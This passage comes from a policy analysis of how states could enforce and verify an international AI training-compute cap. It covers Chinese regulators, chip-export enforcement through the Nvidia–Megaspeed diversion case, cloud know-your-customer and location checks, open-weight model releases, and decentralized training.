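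Officials have had less success where there are many sellers and the product doesn't pass through customs. The Star's *Leaks and backdoors* (2026) reports that China's state security ministry warned in June 2026 about relay services that resell access to foreign models, and advised developers to use authorised platforms. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* describes research by Zilan Qian that found such services operating openly on the Chinese shopping site Taobao in May. If Anthropic's count is right, DeepSeek itself relayed more than 12 million exchanges in 14 days of July. The ministry's warning may not have covered what a laboratory did with its own customers' requests, but it evidently did not make DeepSeek cautious.

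### Can a regulator without independence keep a promise?

Some critics of proposed AI treaties argue that the treaties assume an independent regulator, which China does not have. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), is also the office of a party commission that Xi Jinping chairs. If Chinese regulators enforce only what the leaders want, a treaty would bind Chinese companies only while the leaders wanted it to.

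China set up an electricity regulator in 2003, but the planning commission kept control of prices, and the government abolished the regulator ten years later. In November 2020, officials halted the financial company Ant Group's public share offering two days before trading was due to begin. They had tolerated Ant's lending business for years and acted shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised financial regulators. The decision showed how fast Chinese regulators can act and how much their timing depends on politics.

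The usual reply is that a regulator without independence can still be effective if the central government makes its work a priority, and civil nuclear power is the best example. China's nuclear safety regulator is part of the environment ministry and has no special protection from political pressure. But within a week of the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, the State Council suspended approvals of new reactors and ordered safety checks at existing plants. Approvals did not resume until October 2012. In a 2019 white paper, the government stated that no Chinese power reactor had ever had an incident rated 2 or higher on the seven-level international scale. This is China's own account, but international experts have reviewed the regulator at China's invitation, and a serious release of radiation would be hard to hide from neighbouring countries.

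Nuclear power is an easier case than AI. A handful of state-owned companies run the reactors, so the party appoints the people it supervises, whereas DeepSeek and Moonshot are private. China would also suffer most from an accident at one of its own plants, while much of the benefit of a training cap would go to its rivals. The China National Nuclear Corporation, which operates many of the reactors, is the parent of the company that sold the ring magnets to Pakistan. Chinese leaders apparently cared more about the safety of reactors at home than about what its subsidiary sold abroad.

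The critics are right that no Chinese regulator could hold the leadership to an AI agreement. Their argument is weaker on involuntary defection, because a regulator with the leaders' firm support may control companies better than an independent one that ministries ignore. B would want evidence that the leaders had made the cap a priority of that kind, such as central inspectors and penalties for officials who protect a local laboratory. It would also need to keep checking, since the leaders can withdraw their support without changing any law.

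### What outsiders cannot see

Most of what foreigners know about these instruments comes from unnamed people who spoke to reporters. Reports differ even on basic numbers. Goel cites one that said each approved company could buy up to 75,000 H200s under American licences and another that put the limit at 100,000. The CAC publishes a list of services that have completed a filing, but the list does not show how many it refused or what changes it required. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, told the news agency AFP, in a report republished by The New Indian Express, that outsiders will learn how officials use the new exit bans only after cases occur.

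Public records sometimes reveal chip purchases. Procurement documents showed that a university with close links to the Chinese military bought H200s in October 2026 despite being on an American blacklist, according to *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026). The purchase raises doubts about American export controls, but it is much weaker evidence of disobedience to Beijing, because the planning commission may have approved it.

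Cases where a company quietly ignored an instruction are the hardest to observe. If B hears nothing about large training runs in China, the companies may be obeying the cap, local officials may be protecting a company that isn't, or the central government may have approved a run in secret. The Chinese press is unlikely to investigate, and an engineer whose family needs permission to travel has strong reasons not to talk.

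## Chipmakers and cloud providers as enforcers

A chipmaker or reseller sold the 20,000 chips in country A, and a cloud provider may be renting them out. These suppliers often know more about their customers than officials in Washington or Beijing do. Nvidia sells most of the world's advanced AI chips, and a few companies, led by Amazon, Microsoft and Google, rent out much of the large-scale computing power. A government that cannot watch thousands of possible buyers can instead make these few suppliers delegated enforcers, relying on them to check customers and turn some away.

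Banks already check their customers' identities to stop money laundering. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, a 2023 paper by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, proposed a similar rule for companies that rent out computing power. Above a threshold of computing power set by the government, the provider would have to identify the customer and whoever ultimately controlled it, keep records, and report high-risk cases to officials, who could order the provider to cut the customer off. Egan and Heim also wanted to close a gap in American export controls, which stopped a blacklisted Chinese company from buying certain chips but not from renting them abroad.

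*From Compute to Coercion*, a paper on the due diligence of states, builds on their proposal. It leaves the duty with the state, which could meet part of it by regulating its cloud providers. It does not claim that the companies themselves owe other countries anything under international law.

### What each check shows and misses

| Check | Who can do it | What the state gains | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
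| Customer identity | Chipmaker and cloud provider | The buyer's name and owners | Front companies, resale, and what the customer does |
| Records of large jobs | Cloud provider | Chips used, hours and dates | Jobs split between providers, and developers with their own data centres |
| Reporting | Both | An early lead | Whatever the company overlooked or left out |
| Location of chips | Chipmaker | Roughly where a chip is | Who is using it from elsewhere, and chips that are offline |
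| Refusal of service | Both | An end to new supply or to a running job | Chips already delivered, and other sellers |

A cloud provider can keep useful job records without reading its customers' data. It bills by the chip-hour, so it can tell when a customer has used 10,000 chips continuously for five months. It may not know whether the customer was training a model, although the traffic between the chips gives some indication.

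A chip's location is harder to establish, because its owner could lie. One proposed method relies on the speed of light. A server in a known place sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes less than 6 milliseconds, the chip must be less than 600 kilometres away. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there could not answer a Singapore server in under 38 milliseconds. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key or never connects the chip to the internet. It also cannot detect a developer in Shanghai who rents a chip in Singapore, legally or illegally.

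Chipmakers and cloud providers differ most in what they can do about a violation. A cloud provider can stop a 20,000-chip training run on day 100 by closing the customer's account. A chipmaker loses most of its influence once it delivers the chips, though it can still withhold spare parts, software updates and the next generation of chips.

### American rules in December 2026

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report those training large models. The reporting requirement was based on a Biden executive order that Trump revoked in January 2025.

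The gap that Egan and Heim described stayed largely open until November 2026, when the Commerce Department's export control bureau issued a rule to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around chip export limits (BIS 2026). According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters have needed a licence since 19 November for advanced chips that will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China or with an ultimate parent there. They also need a licence to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, unless the user is a qualifying American-owned company.

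In practice, sellers now have to find out who owns their customers' customers. But like other export controls, the rule would not help Washington keep a promise about domestic training runs.

Location checks depend mostly on the companies. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in 2025, would require exporters to build location checks into controlled chips and report suspected diversion. On 4 December 2026 the chairmen of two House committees were still urging Congress to pass export control legislation by the end of the year (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview*, 2026). Nvidia has developed its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, to identify and locate its chips, but its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators that some customers and countries might not accept it (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang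 hearing*, 2026).

### Megaspeed's purchases

The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is the best available test of how well a chipmaker works as an enforcer. The company is mainly accused of helping to divert restricted Nvidia chips to China, which it denies. No court had ruled on the allegation by early December 2026.

Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman who is not related to Jensen Huang, founded Megaspeed in 2023. Nvidia approved the company within four days of its creation, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to a Bloomberg report in Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). Four days is very little time to vet a new customer, unless Nvidia already knew the people behind it. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) puts Megaspeed's reported purchases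 at more than 136,000 chips, for $4.6–4.8 billion.

Reuters later obtained records of 110 internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion. That total includes deposits, loans and data centre agreements, so it does not measure chips delivered. Some of the largest entries involve Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba, including a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's most advanced family. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) makes clear that the records do not show any hardware reaching China. They are also consistent with a business that rented computing power to Chinese companies from data centres abroad, a practice the rules of the time did not fully cover.

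American officials had been suspicious since 2024. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) gives the timeline that the Commerce and Justice departments published. Commerce asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed in May 2025. In June, American agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation.

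Singapore had begun its own inquiry in February 2025 into suspected false declarations about server purchases, according to *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026). The police found too little evidence that Alice Huang had committed this offence, but warned her for knowingly giving inaccurate information that played down her role in the company. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people.

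### Nvidia's assurances

Nvidia told Bloomberg in mid-November 2025 that its inventory checks had accounted for all of Megaspeed's chips. By its account, American officials had also answered no when it asked if it had to stop supplying Megaspeed. A year later, the company gave a firmer account, saying it had banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025.

Both statements could be true if the ban was voluntary, but other evidence is hard to reconcile with them. The government's timeline also dates the ban to June, but Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told House investigators that he ordered it in October, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the committee's Republican majority.

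Whichever date is right, Megaspeed kept receiving Nvidia chips after the ban. Stanciuc (2026), in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban*, relays Bloomberg's finding from Malaysian trade records that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025. If each performed 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, together they could pass the cap of 10²⁶ in about 66 days. Nvidia says that Commerce has let it supply Megaspeed with parts and replacements since the ban, but that hardly explains a delivery worth $787 million. Teter's interview suggests a simpler explanation. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, and he indicated that it may never have told them about the ban.

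Bloomberg also found that Nvidia told American officials Megaspeed had bought 50,000 fewer chips through these partners than it actually had. Nvidia also told them that it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of those operators said they held no Megaspeed hardware. These errors show that Nvidia could not reliably count one customer's chips even when officials were already asking about them, though they do not prove that it meant to mislead anyone.

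The strongest reported evidence of diversion comes from Shanghai. In late November 2026, Bloomberg reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a data centre there with links to Alice Huang. The Business Times reports in *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) that the equipment included a GB300 NVL72, a cabinet of 72 chips. Stan (2026) reports in *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* that Bloomberg traced the cabinet to the server maker Gigabyte, and that a Chinese company called Shuoyao had pledged it as security for a loan. Shuoyao describes its ties to Megaspeed as ordinary commercial cooperation. Bloomberg's reporting, if correct, shows that restricted chips reached China, but not that Megaspeed sent them.

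On 23 November the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, Apex and five other companies on its Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to supply them, which they will almost certainly not get. The rule cites a "significant risk" of diversion but does not assert that any took place, according to Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). Alibaba disputes Apex's listing. Megaspeed has hired an American law firm to conduct a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

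### What officials told Nvidia

Nvidia defends its sales to Megaspeed partly by saying that nobody in government told it to stop. It says it received no "is-informed" letter requiring a licence for those sales. Megaspeed was not on the Entity List until November 2026. Jensen Huang also says that no official ever briefed him about Alice Huang, whom some American officials suspect of working with Chinese intelligence. China rejects that suspicion, and Reuters could not verify it.

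A request for a customer's sales records is a fairly clear hint, and if Nvidia imposed its ban a month later, it evidently took the hint. But a hint leaves the seller to decide how much to do. Gioino (2026) reports in *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* that members of both parties want to know why the administration did not go further. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, asked why it had not shared its security concerns with Nvidia. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, ordered Commerce to preserve its records and asked for a list of every is-informed letter since January 2025. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that Commerce had reportedly muzzled the investigators, an allegation that remains unproven.

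For over a year after Commerce opened its investigation, the government did not act publicly on its suspicions, while the company did not fully understand its own sales data. Delegation works badly in these conditions because each side can say it was waiting for the other. With little effort, BIS could have issued a formal notice requiring Nvidia to pass it on to every server maker within days, which would probably have prevented the November imports.

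### Huang's testimony

Jensen Huang resigned on 12 November 2026 after reports of a relationship with Alice Huang, and Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later. On 1 December he testified under oath to two House committees behind closed doors for more than 11 hours. *Jensen Huang tells Congress ‘national security must set the boundaries’* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises his written statement. In it, he said he believed that Nvidia had complied with every export control law and had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them. He also said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China.

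In 2025 Huang said, though not under oath, that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026) records that in the interview he no longer denied smuggling and called it a "complex problem". Meeks, from the committee's minority party, confirmed that Huang now agreed that some Nvidia chips had reached China.

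Huang could not recall, or did not know, how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had carried out on Megaspeed, or why it had stopped selling to it. He said Teter was responsible for such checks. By the committee's count, he answered "I do not recall" 138 times and "I don't know" 122 times. The two chairmen accused him of "willful blindness". The counts are weak evidence, because a careful witness facing hostile questions may well say he doesn't recall. It is more telling that the head of Nvidia could not describe the checks on its largest customer in the region.

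Two days later Huang told the Senate Banking Committee in public: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He said the leaks happened further along the supply chain, after Nvidia had sold its chips to computer makers (Decoding Fox News, 2026, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony*). When Senator Andy Kim asked about companies that rent out computing power, Huang replied that the end users were "not my customers". He also said Nvidia was still investigating companies with links to Megaspeed, some of which it had only learned about from recent press reports. That day a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

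His answer about end users is probably accurate. Nvidia knows the server maker, the server maker knows the cloud company, and the cloud company knows who rents the chips. Unless the law requires each of them to pass this information back, Nvidia, which has the most technical knowledge of the chips, may know the least about who uses them.

### How many chips do smugglers move?

The Justice Department has proved smuggling in other cases. In December 2025 it announced that Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty. Between October 2024 and May 2025 they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, using false paperwork to hide what the goods were and where they were going. The department also alleged that others in the network bought chips through front buyers, so a check on the first buyer would have found an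 American customer with an American address. It alleged that they then took the chips to American warehouses and replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

Dennis (2026), in *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China*, counts four federal cases since 2025 that involve shell companies and false documents. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 allegedly smuggled servers. If each server holds eight chips, as many AI servers do, the case would involve more than 7,000 chips.

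The total number of smuggled chips is much less certain. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The run in country A uses twice the low estimate, and 140,000 chips would be enough for seven such runs. The estimate rests on news reports, court cases and judgements about how much smuggling goes undetected, so it could be much too high or much too low. It also covers only 2024, before most of the events in the Megaspeed affair.

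### The cost of refusing a sale

Suppose a suspicious-looking buyer offers a chipmaker $100 million for chips. At a gross margin of 75%, roughly Nvidia's, the sale yields $75 million in gross profit. The maximum civil fine under American export law is generally twice the value of the transaction, or $200 million here. A company that cared only about money would refuse the sale only if it thought the chance of being caught and fined in full was above 37.5%. Few smuggling schemes carry that much risk for the original seller, which can usually say it did not know about them.

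This calculation leaves out several reasons for sellers to be careful. Executives can go to prison, and a government can withhold licences worth far more than one sale. Refusing a sale also costs a chipmaker less when chips are scarce, because it can sell them to someone else. A cloud provider with idle machines loses the revenue when it turns a customer away. But punishment can be slow. In 2025 Cadence, an American maker of chip design software, agreed to pay more than $140 million over sales of about $45 million to a Chinese military university, but the sales had begun ten years earlier.

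The conflict of interest can affect much smaller decisions than whether to break the law. Teter told the House investigators that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. That judgement is defensible because large data centres do misplace equipment, but a company that profits from the customer has a strong incentive to make it.

Nvidia also helped shape the rules it was supposed to apply. Teter said Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, sent him draft security conditions in early 2026 for selling H200 chips to China. Teter passed them to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps others, combined their edits, and presented the Chinese companies' position on a call with several US agencies at Kessler's request. The conditions were meant to protect the United States from some of the same buyers, although regulators often consult industry and Chinese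 buyers knew best which conditions they could meet. Nvidia also lobbies on export controls, and Huang spent much of his written statement of 1 December arguing against tightening them.

A personal interest may have made matters worse. Investigators asked Teter whether Huang had wanted him to raise Megaspeed with the government as a favour to Alice Huang, and he replied that one "must consider the possibility". No law on chip sales can rule out such motives, which is a reason not to let a company's executives decide alone whether a large customer is safe.

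### Four remedies

Strict liability would make a chipmaker pay whenever its restricted chips turned up somewhere prohibited, even if it hadn't known. At present a seller's liability for what a customer does later depends mostly on knowledge, which gives the seller a reason not to ask questions. Strict liability removes that reason, but the fine would have to be much lower for a chipmaker that promptly reported a diversion, as it would for a state that reports an overrun. It would also be unfair to hold Nvidia fully responsible for a theft from a warehouse it had never heard of. A better version might require the buyer to pay a deposit on each chip, larger than the premium smugglers would pay, and refund it once an inspector confirmed that the chip was still in place.

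An auditor can usually detect losses large enough to matter for a training cap by inspecting a small sample of chips. Suppose a customer owns 136,000 chips and has secretly moved 20,000 of them. An auditor who picks 19 chips at random and asks to see each one has about a 95% chance of picking at least one that is missing. Finding a loss of only 72 chips with the same confidence would take a sample of about 5,500. However, the auditor must choose from a complete list, and Nvidia's list for Megaspeed was reportedly 50,000 chips short. The auditor must also be independent. Megaspeed is paying for its own census, so officials should repeat part of it.

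The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would reward the people who know most about smuggling by paying whistleblowers a share of the fines resulting from their reports. Ten per cent of a $200 million fine, for example, would be $20 million, far more than most warehouse managers could earn by keeping quiet. The trader who exposed Toshiba Machine in the 1980s reportedly asked the company for money first, and a bounty would have given him a reason to go straight to the authorities. However, bounties could also encourage false accusations and endanger informants in countries where the police protect smugglers.

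Technical checks such as timed location messages don't rely on the seller's word if someone else runs the servers and holds the results. If a location tool reports only to Nvidia, others still have to trust what Nvidia says. These checks will also take years to cover most chips, because older ones lack the necessary features.

Random audits, drawn from a list that officials have checked against customs records, look like the best first step. They need no new hardware and work on old chips. They would also have caught the two errors that Bloomberg reported, since Malaysian trade data, which Nvidia did not control, revealed the November imports. Bounties would also help when the list is false.

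### Would a rival believe the report?

Suppose country A is the United States, country B is China, and Nvidia and the large cloud companies report that nobody in the United States has exceeded the cap. China would have several reasons to doubt them. The reports would go first to the American government, which could withhold an awkward one. The companies also depend on that government for contracts and export licences. According to Huang, Trump telephoned him twice during his brief absence from Nvidia, and Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure the board about his return. Beijing will not regard such a company as neutral. It has also complained about the security of Nvidia's H20 chip, so it would surely suspect that a location check was a tool for spying.

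American politicians also distrust Nvidia, but for the opposite reason. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), Scott asks whether "supposedly American companies" can be trusted with such technology without constant oversight. A rival government has little reason to accept Nvidia's assurances about a whole country if Nvidia's own government doubts its assurances about one customer.

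A cloud provider that reports its own large customer is giving up revenue, so B can take the report seriously, as officials did with Amazon's warning about Fable 5. A provider loses no revenue by reporting that nothing has happened, so that report should count for little unless B can compare it with other evidence, such as electricity use or a third country's customs data.

China's equivalents would be the chipmaker Huawei and cloud providers such as Alibaba, Tencent and the state-owned China Telecom. They already check customers' real names, and Beijing could order them to report large training runs without a new statute. But Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent also train their own models, so each would be reporting on itself and its direct competitors. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have the same problem in the United States, whereas Nvidia earns most of its money selling chips to other companies.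 China Telecom has less reason to protect a customer's business, though it could hardly refuse an order from the party to leave a run out of its records. Reports from these companies could help Beijing find a disobedient laboratory, but a foreign government would learn very little from them about a run that Beijing had approved.

Smuggled chips create a further difficulty in China. If a Chinese company entered them honestly in a register that foreign inspectors can read, it would expose its suppliers to American prosecution. It would therefore have a reason to hide them even if it did not intend to break the cap, and tens of thousands of chips might go unregistered. The United States could remove that reason by promising not to use the register in smuggling cases, but Congress would find that very hard to accept after the hearings of December 2026.

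## Open-weight models and decentralized training outside government reach

The Commerce Department's letter of June 2026 worked because Anthropic's models ran only on computers that the company owned or rented. It could not have restricted an open-weight model that people had already downloaded. Governments also have trouble controlling people who modify such a model and groups who train a new one together over the internet. These problems differ in who is answerable and when the state loses control, though policy debates often merge them.

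### Publication cannot be undone

A company controls who has copies of its model until it publishes the weights. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) notes that Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, began selling access to the model on 23 October 2026 and promised to release the weights by 4 November. During those 12 days, officials in Beijing could have ordered Moonshot to withhold them. After the release, an order could remove the file from Moonshot's website, but other people would still have the copies they had downloaded.

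Developers sometimes use this interval for their own checks. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Abdullahi, in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the weights to finish safety work. It published them within about two months.

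A developer's safeguards lose most of their effect once it releases a model's weights. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes tests by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, the previous version of GLM, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it received. A company that finds such a weakness in a closed model can fix it for every user that day, but it cannot fix copies of an open-weight model that other people hold.

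The publisher of an open-weight model is usually a known company, so its government can require a test or licence before release and punish a company that skips it. If country A has promised country B to impose such a requirement and enforce it, and does not, B can complain about A's failure to regulate. A can also prosecute someone who commits a crime with a downloaded copy, but it cannot credibly promise that nobody on its territory has one.

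### How long closed models stay ahead

The gap between closed and open-weight models shows roughly how long a government can expect a new capability to stay with companies it can regulate. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had reached the hacking ability of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. The UK's AI Security Institute had tested slightly older open-weight models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* and found a lag of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

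The gap in general ability looks smaller. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score on a combined index. On 3 December, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out, and it grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears.

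These figures depend heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions outsiders can't see. The private benchmarks are probably the better guide, since developers can prepare for public ones, deliberately or not. Laboratories also have stronger unreleased models, so the true gap is longer. But even ten months gives a government little time to pass a law and hire inspectors.

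### Modifying a published model

Changing a finished model takes far less computing than making one. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads. They then turned it into a chatbot with 14.8 billion more tokens, about 1.3% as many. By a common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, this second stage would have taken about 6 × 10²¹ operations. Eight of the chips in the 20,000-chip example could do that in a little over three weeks. The cap of 10²⁶ operations is about 16,000 times higher.

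AI agents can do some of this work. In *ImportAI 449*, Clark (2026) describes a benchmark that gave agents ten hours on a single H100 chip to improve small published models. The best agent raised the average score from 7.5% to 23.2%. Human teams at the laboratories that built the models had reached 51.1%, but these results date from early 2026 and the agents were improving quickly.

Modifying an open-weight model can also be a major project. According to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Z.ai says that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from further training. GLM-5.2 was already public in June, and Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. An official who had tested only the June model would have underestimated what a well-funded developer could make of it within two months. Tests before publication should therefore include a serious attempt to improve the model.

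The person who modifies a model is the obvious one to hold responsible, though a publisher who could have foreseen a dangerous change might share the blame. Once the original weights are public, the state has no practical control over small modifications but keeps some over large ones, because they still need many chips and a cloud provider may notice.

If a cap includes the operations used to train the starting model, a student could break the law by adding a few days' training on one chip to a published model that had already used almost 10²⁶ operations. A could exempt additions below, say, 10²⁴ operations, provided it counted successive additions by the same developer together. The exemption would apply to the student but not to a company that added 5 × 10²⁵ operations.

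### Training over the internet

Decentralized training means training one model on computers in many places, often with many owners. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes large cloud companies that link their own data centres from communities that pool computers over the internet. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* illustrates the first kind with a 10-gigawatt training run across a dozen sites. A regulator could find those sites and hold one company responsible for all of them, but it would be harder to hold anyone responsible for community training.

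Slow connections used to make decentralized training impractical. In ordinary training, the chips exchange results after every small step. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training a model with 671 billion parameters this way would take 5,000 years over typical home connections. Newer methods let each participant train its own copy of the model for many steps and then share a compressed summary of the changes. In the Covenant run, participants computed for 20 minutes and then spent about 70 seconds exchanging updates.

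| Model | Date | Parameters | Who supplied the chips | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Late 2024 | 10 billion | Up to 14 approved sites with 112 chips | 6 × 10²² |
| Consilience | 2025 | 40 billion | Approved participants | About 3 × 10²³ |
| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | At least 70 participants, about 17 at a time | About 5 × 10²³ |
| Marin (centralized) | Begun August 2026 | 535 billion | One project with 792 chips | 2.7 × 10²⁴ planned |

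The totals for Consilience and Covenant come from the six-operations rule. Epoch AI estimates that the largest training runs over the internet up to December 2025 used about a thousandth as much computing as frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. The Covenant run used roughly 160 chips at a time, compared with the tens to hundreds of thousands that Clark says frontier developers use. The Covenant model scored 67.1% on a standard knowledge test, slightly above a model of similar size that Meta released in 2023.

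Marin shows what an open project can do with one good cluster, although it is not decentralized. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) explains that a foundation of Nvidia's chief executive and his wife donated the computing. The planned total, reported in Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), is more than five times Covenant's.

Announcements of much larger decentralized models deserve caution. In April 2026, BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* described plans for a trillion-parameter model on the network that had produced Covenant. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic I*, which came out of an open competition on that network between June and August, has 10 billion parameters. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* announces distributed training at the scale of 100 billion parameters, but size alone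 is a poor measure of the computing used, since a developer can train a huge model very briefly.

Anyone with suitable hardware could join the Covenant run, but it was only partly anonymous. A named organisation, Covenant AI, designed it and published the results. Software filtered the contributions, and participants exchanged updates through storage at Cloudflare, an American company. Each participant needed at least eight advanced Nvidia chips, which cost about $50 an hour according to Macrocosmos, which promotes a rival method. A government could hold the organisers responsible, along with any participants on its territory who knew the run was illegal.

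However, no single government could be sure of stopping such a run. On average, 24 participants were active and 17 contributed to each round, so others could step in when someone left. If A shut down everyone on its territory, the rest might carry on. Each participant also held a full copy of the model during training, so no single company could later decide to keep it private. A gradually loses control as the organisers and enough of the chips end up abroad.

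An AI agreement should say in advance which state is responsible for a decentralized training run. It could assign responsibility to the state where the organisers are based, and require every other party to stop participants on its territory once it receives a warning.

### Could these networks reach the cap?

The computing used in decentralized training runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training, according to Epoch AI. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch doubts this will happen this decade, because it would require bringing enormous numbers of chips into the networks.

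To estimate how large decentralized training runs could become, Epoch looked at two earlier networks. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to medical research, could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days at its peak. Bitcoin's equipment is worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations. Epoch concludes that decentralized runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger, and that the current growth could last three to six years. The second conclusion doesn't seem to follow from the first, because at the current rate of 20-fold a year, runs would grow that much in 1.3 to 2.8 years.

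If Covenant is representative, growth has also slowed, to about fivefold a year. It used about eight times as much computing as INTELLECT-1 did some 15 months earlier. Bitcoin may be a poor comparison too, because it pays miners in a currency they can sell at once. Training also becomes less efficient as more participants join. Epoch roughly extrapolates that a run with 10,000 participants would need six times as many operations as a centralized run to get the same result.

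Decentralized training could exceed a fixed compute cap without catching up with the frontier. A run 200 times the size of Covenant's would pass 10²⁶ operations. Reaching that size would take less than two years at 20-fold annual growth, and a little over three at fivefold. The 2025 draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute sets its limit at 10²⁴ operations, about twice what the Covenant run used. Marin's planned total already exceeds that limit.

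### Companies that move and states that do not sign

The company behind the 20,000-chip run could also move to country C, which has signed nothing. A's inspectors would lose access to the company's buildings, but A would keep some influence. It could extend the cap to its own citizens abroad, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention do with their ban, and it could deny the company chips, cloud services and customers. Manus moved from China to Singapore, but Beijing still undid its sale to Meta. That worked because Meta was a large public company that wanted to obey. A firm with loyal investors in C and no plans to return to A would have less to fear from A.

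The institute, usually called MIRI, has since explained how its agreement would handle relocation and states that do not join. Parties would forbid their people and companies to fund, host, teach, publish or otherwise help banned research anywhere. Inspectors would interview researchers, former AI developers would get paid jobs in safer work, and those who went abroad to continue banned research would risk arrest. The First Amendment would make parts of this very hard to enforce in the United States. China could apply such rules more easily because it already restricts travel by leading AI specialists.

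States that joined the agreement would get access to supervised computing, while those that stayed out would face import bans on their AI services and could not buy advanced chips. MIRI thinks a coalition including the United States, China and their close allies could make it virtually impossible for others to produce state-of-the-art chips. This is plausible, because a single Dutch company makes the most advanced lithography machines and one Taiwanese company makes almost all the processors. But it assumes that the United States and China both join and that their allies follow.

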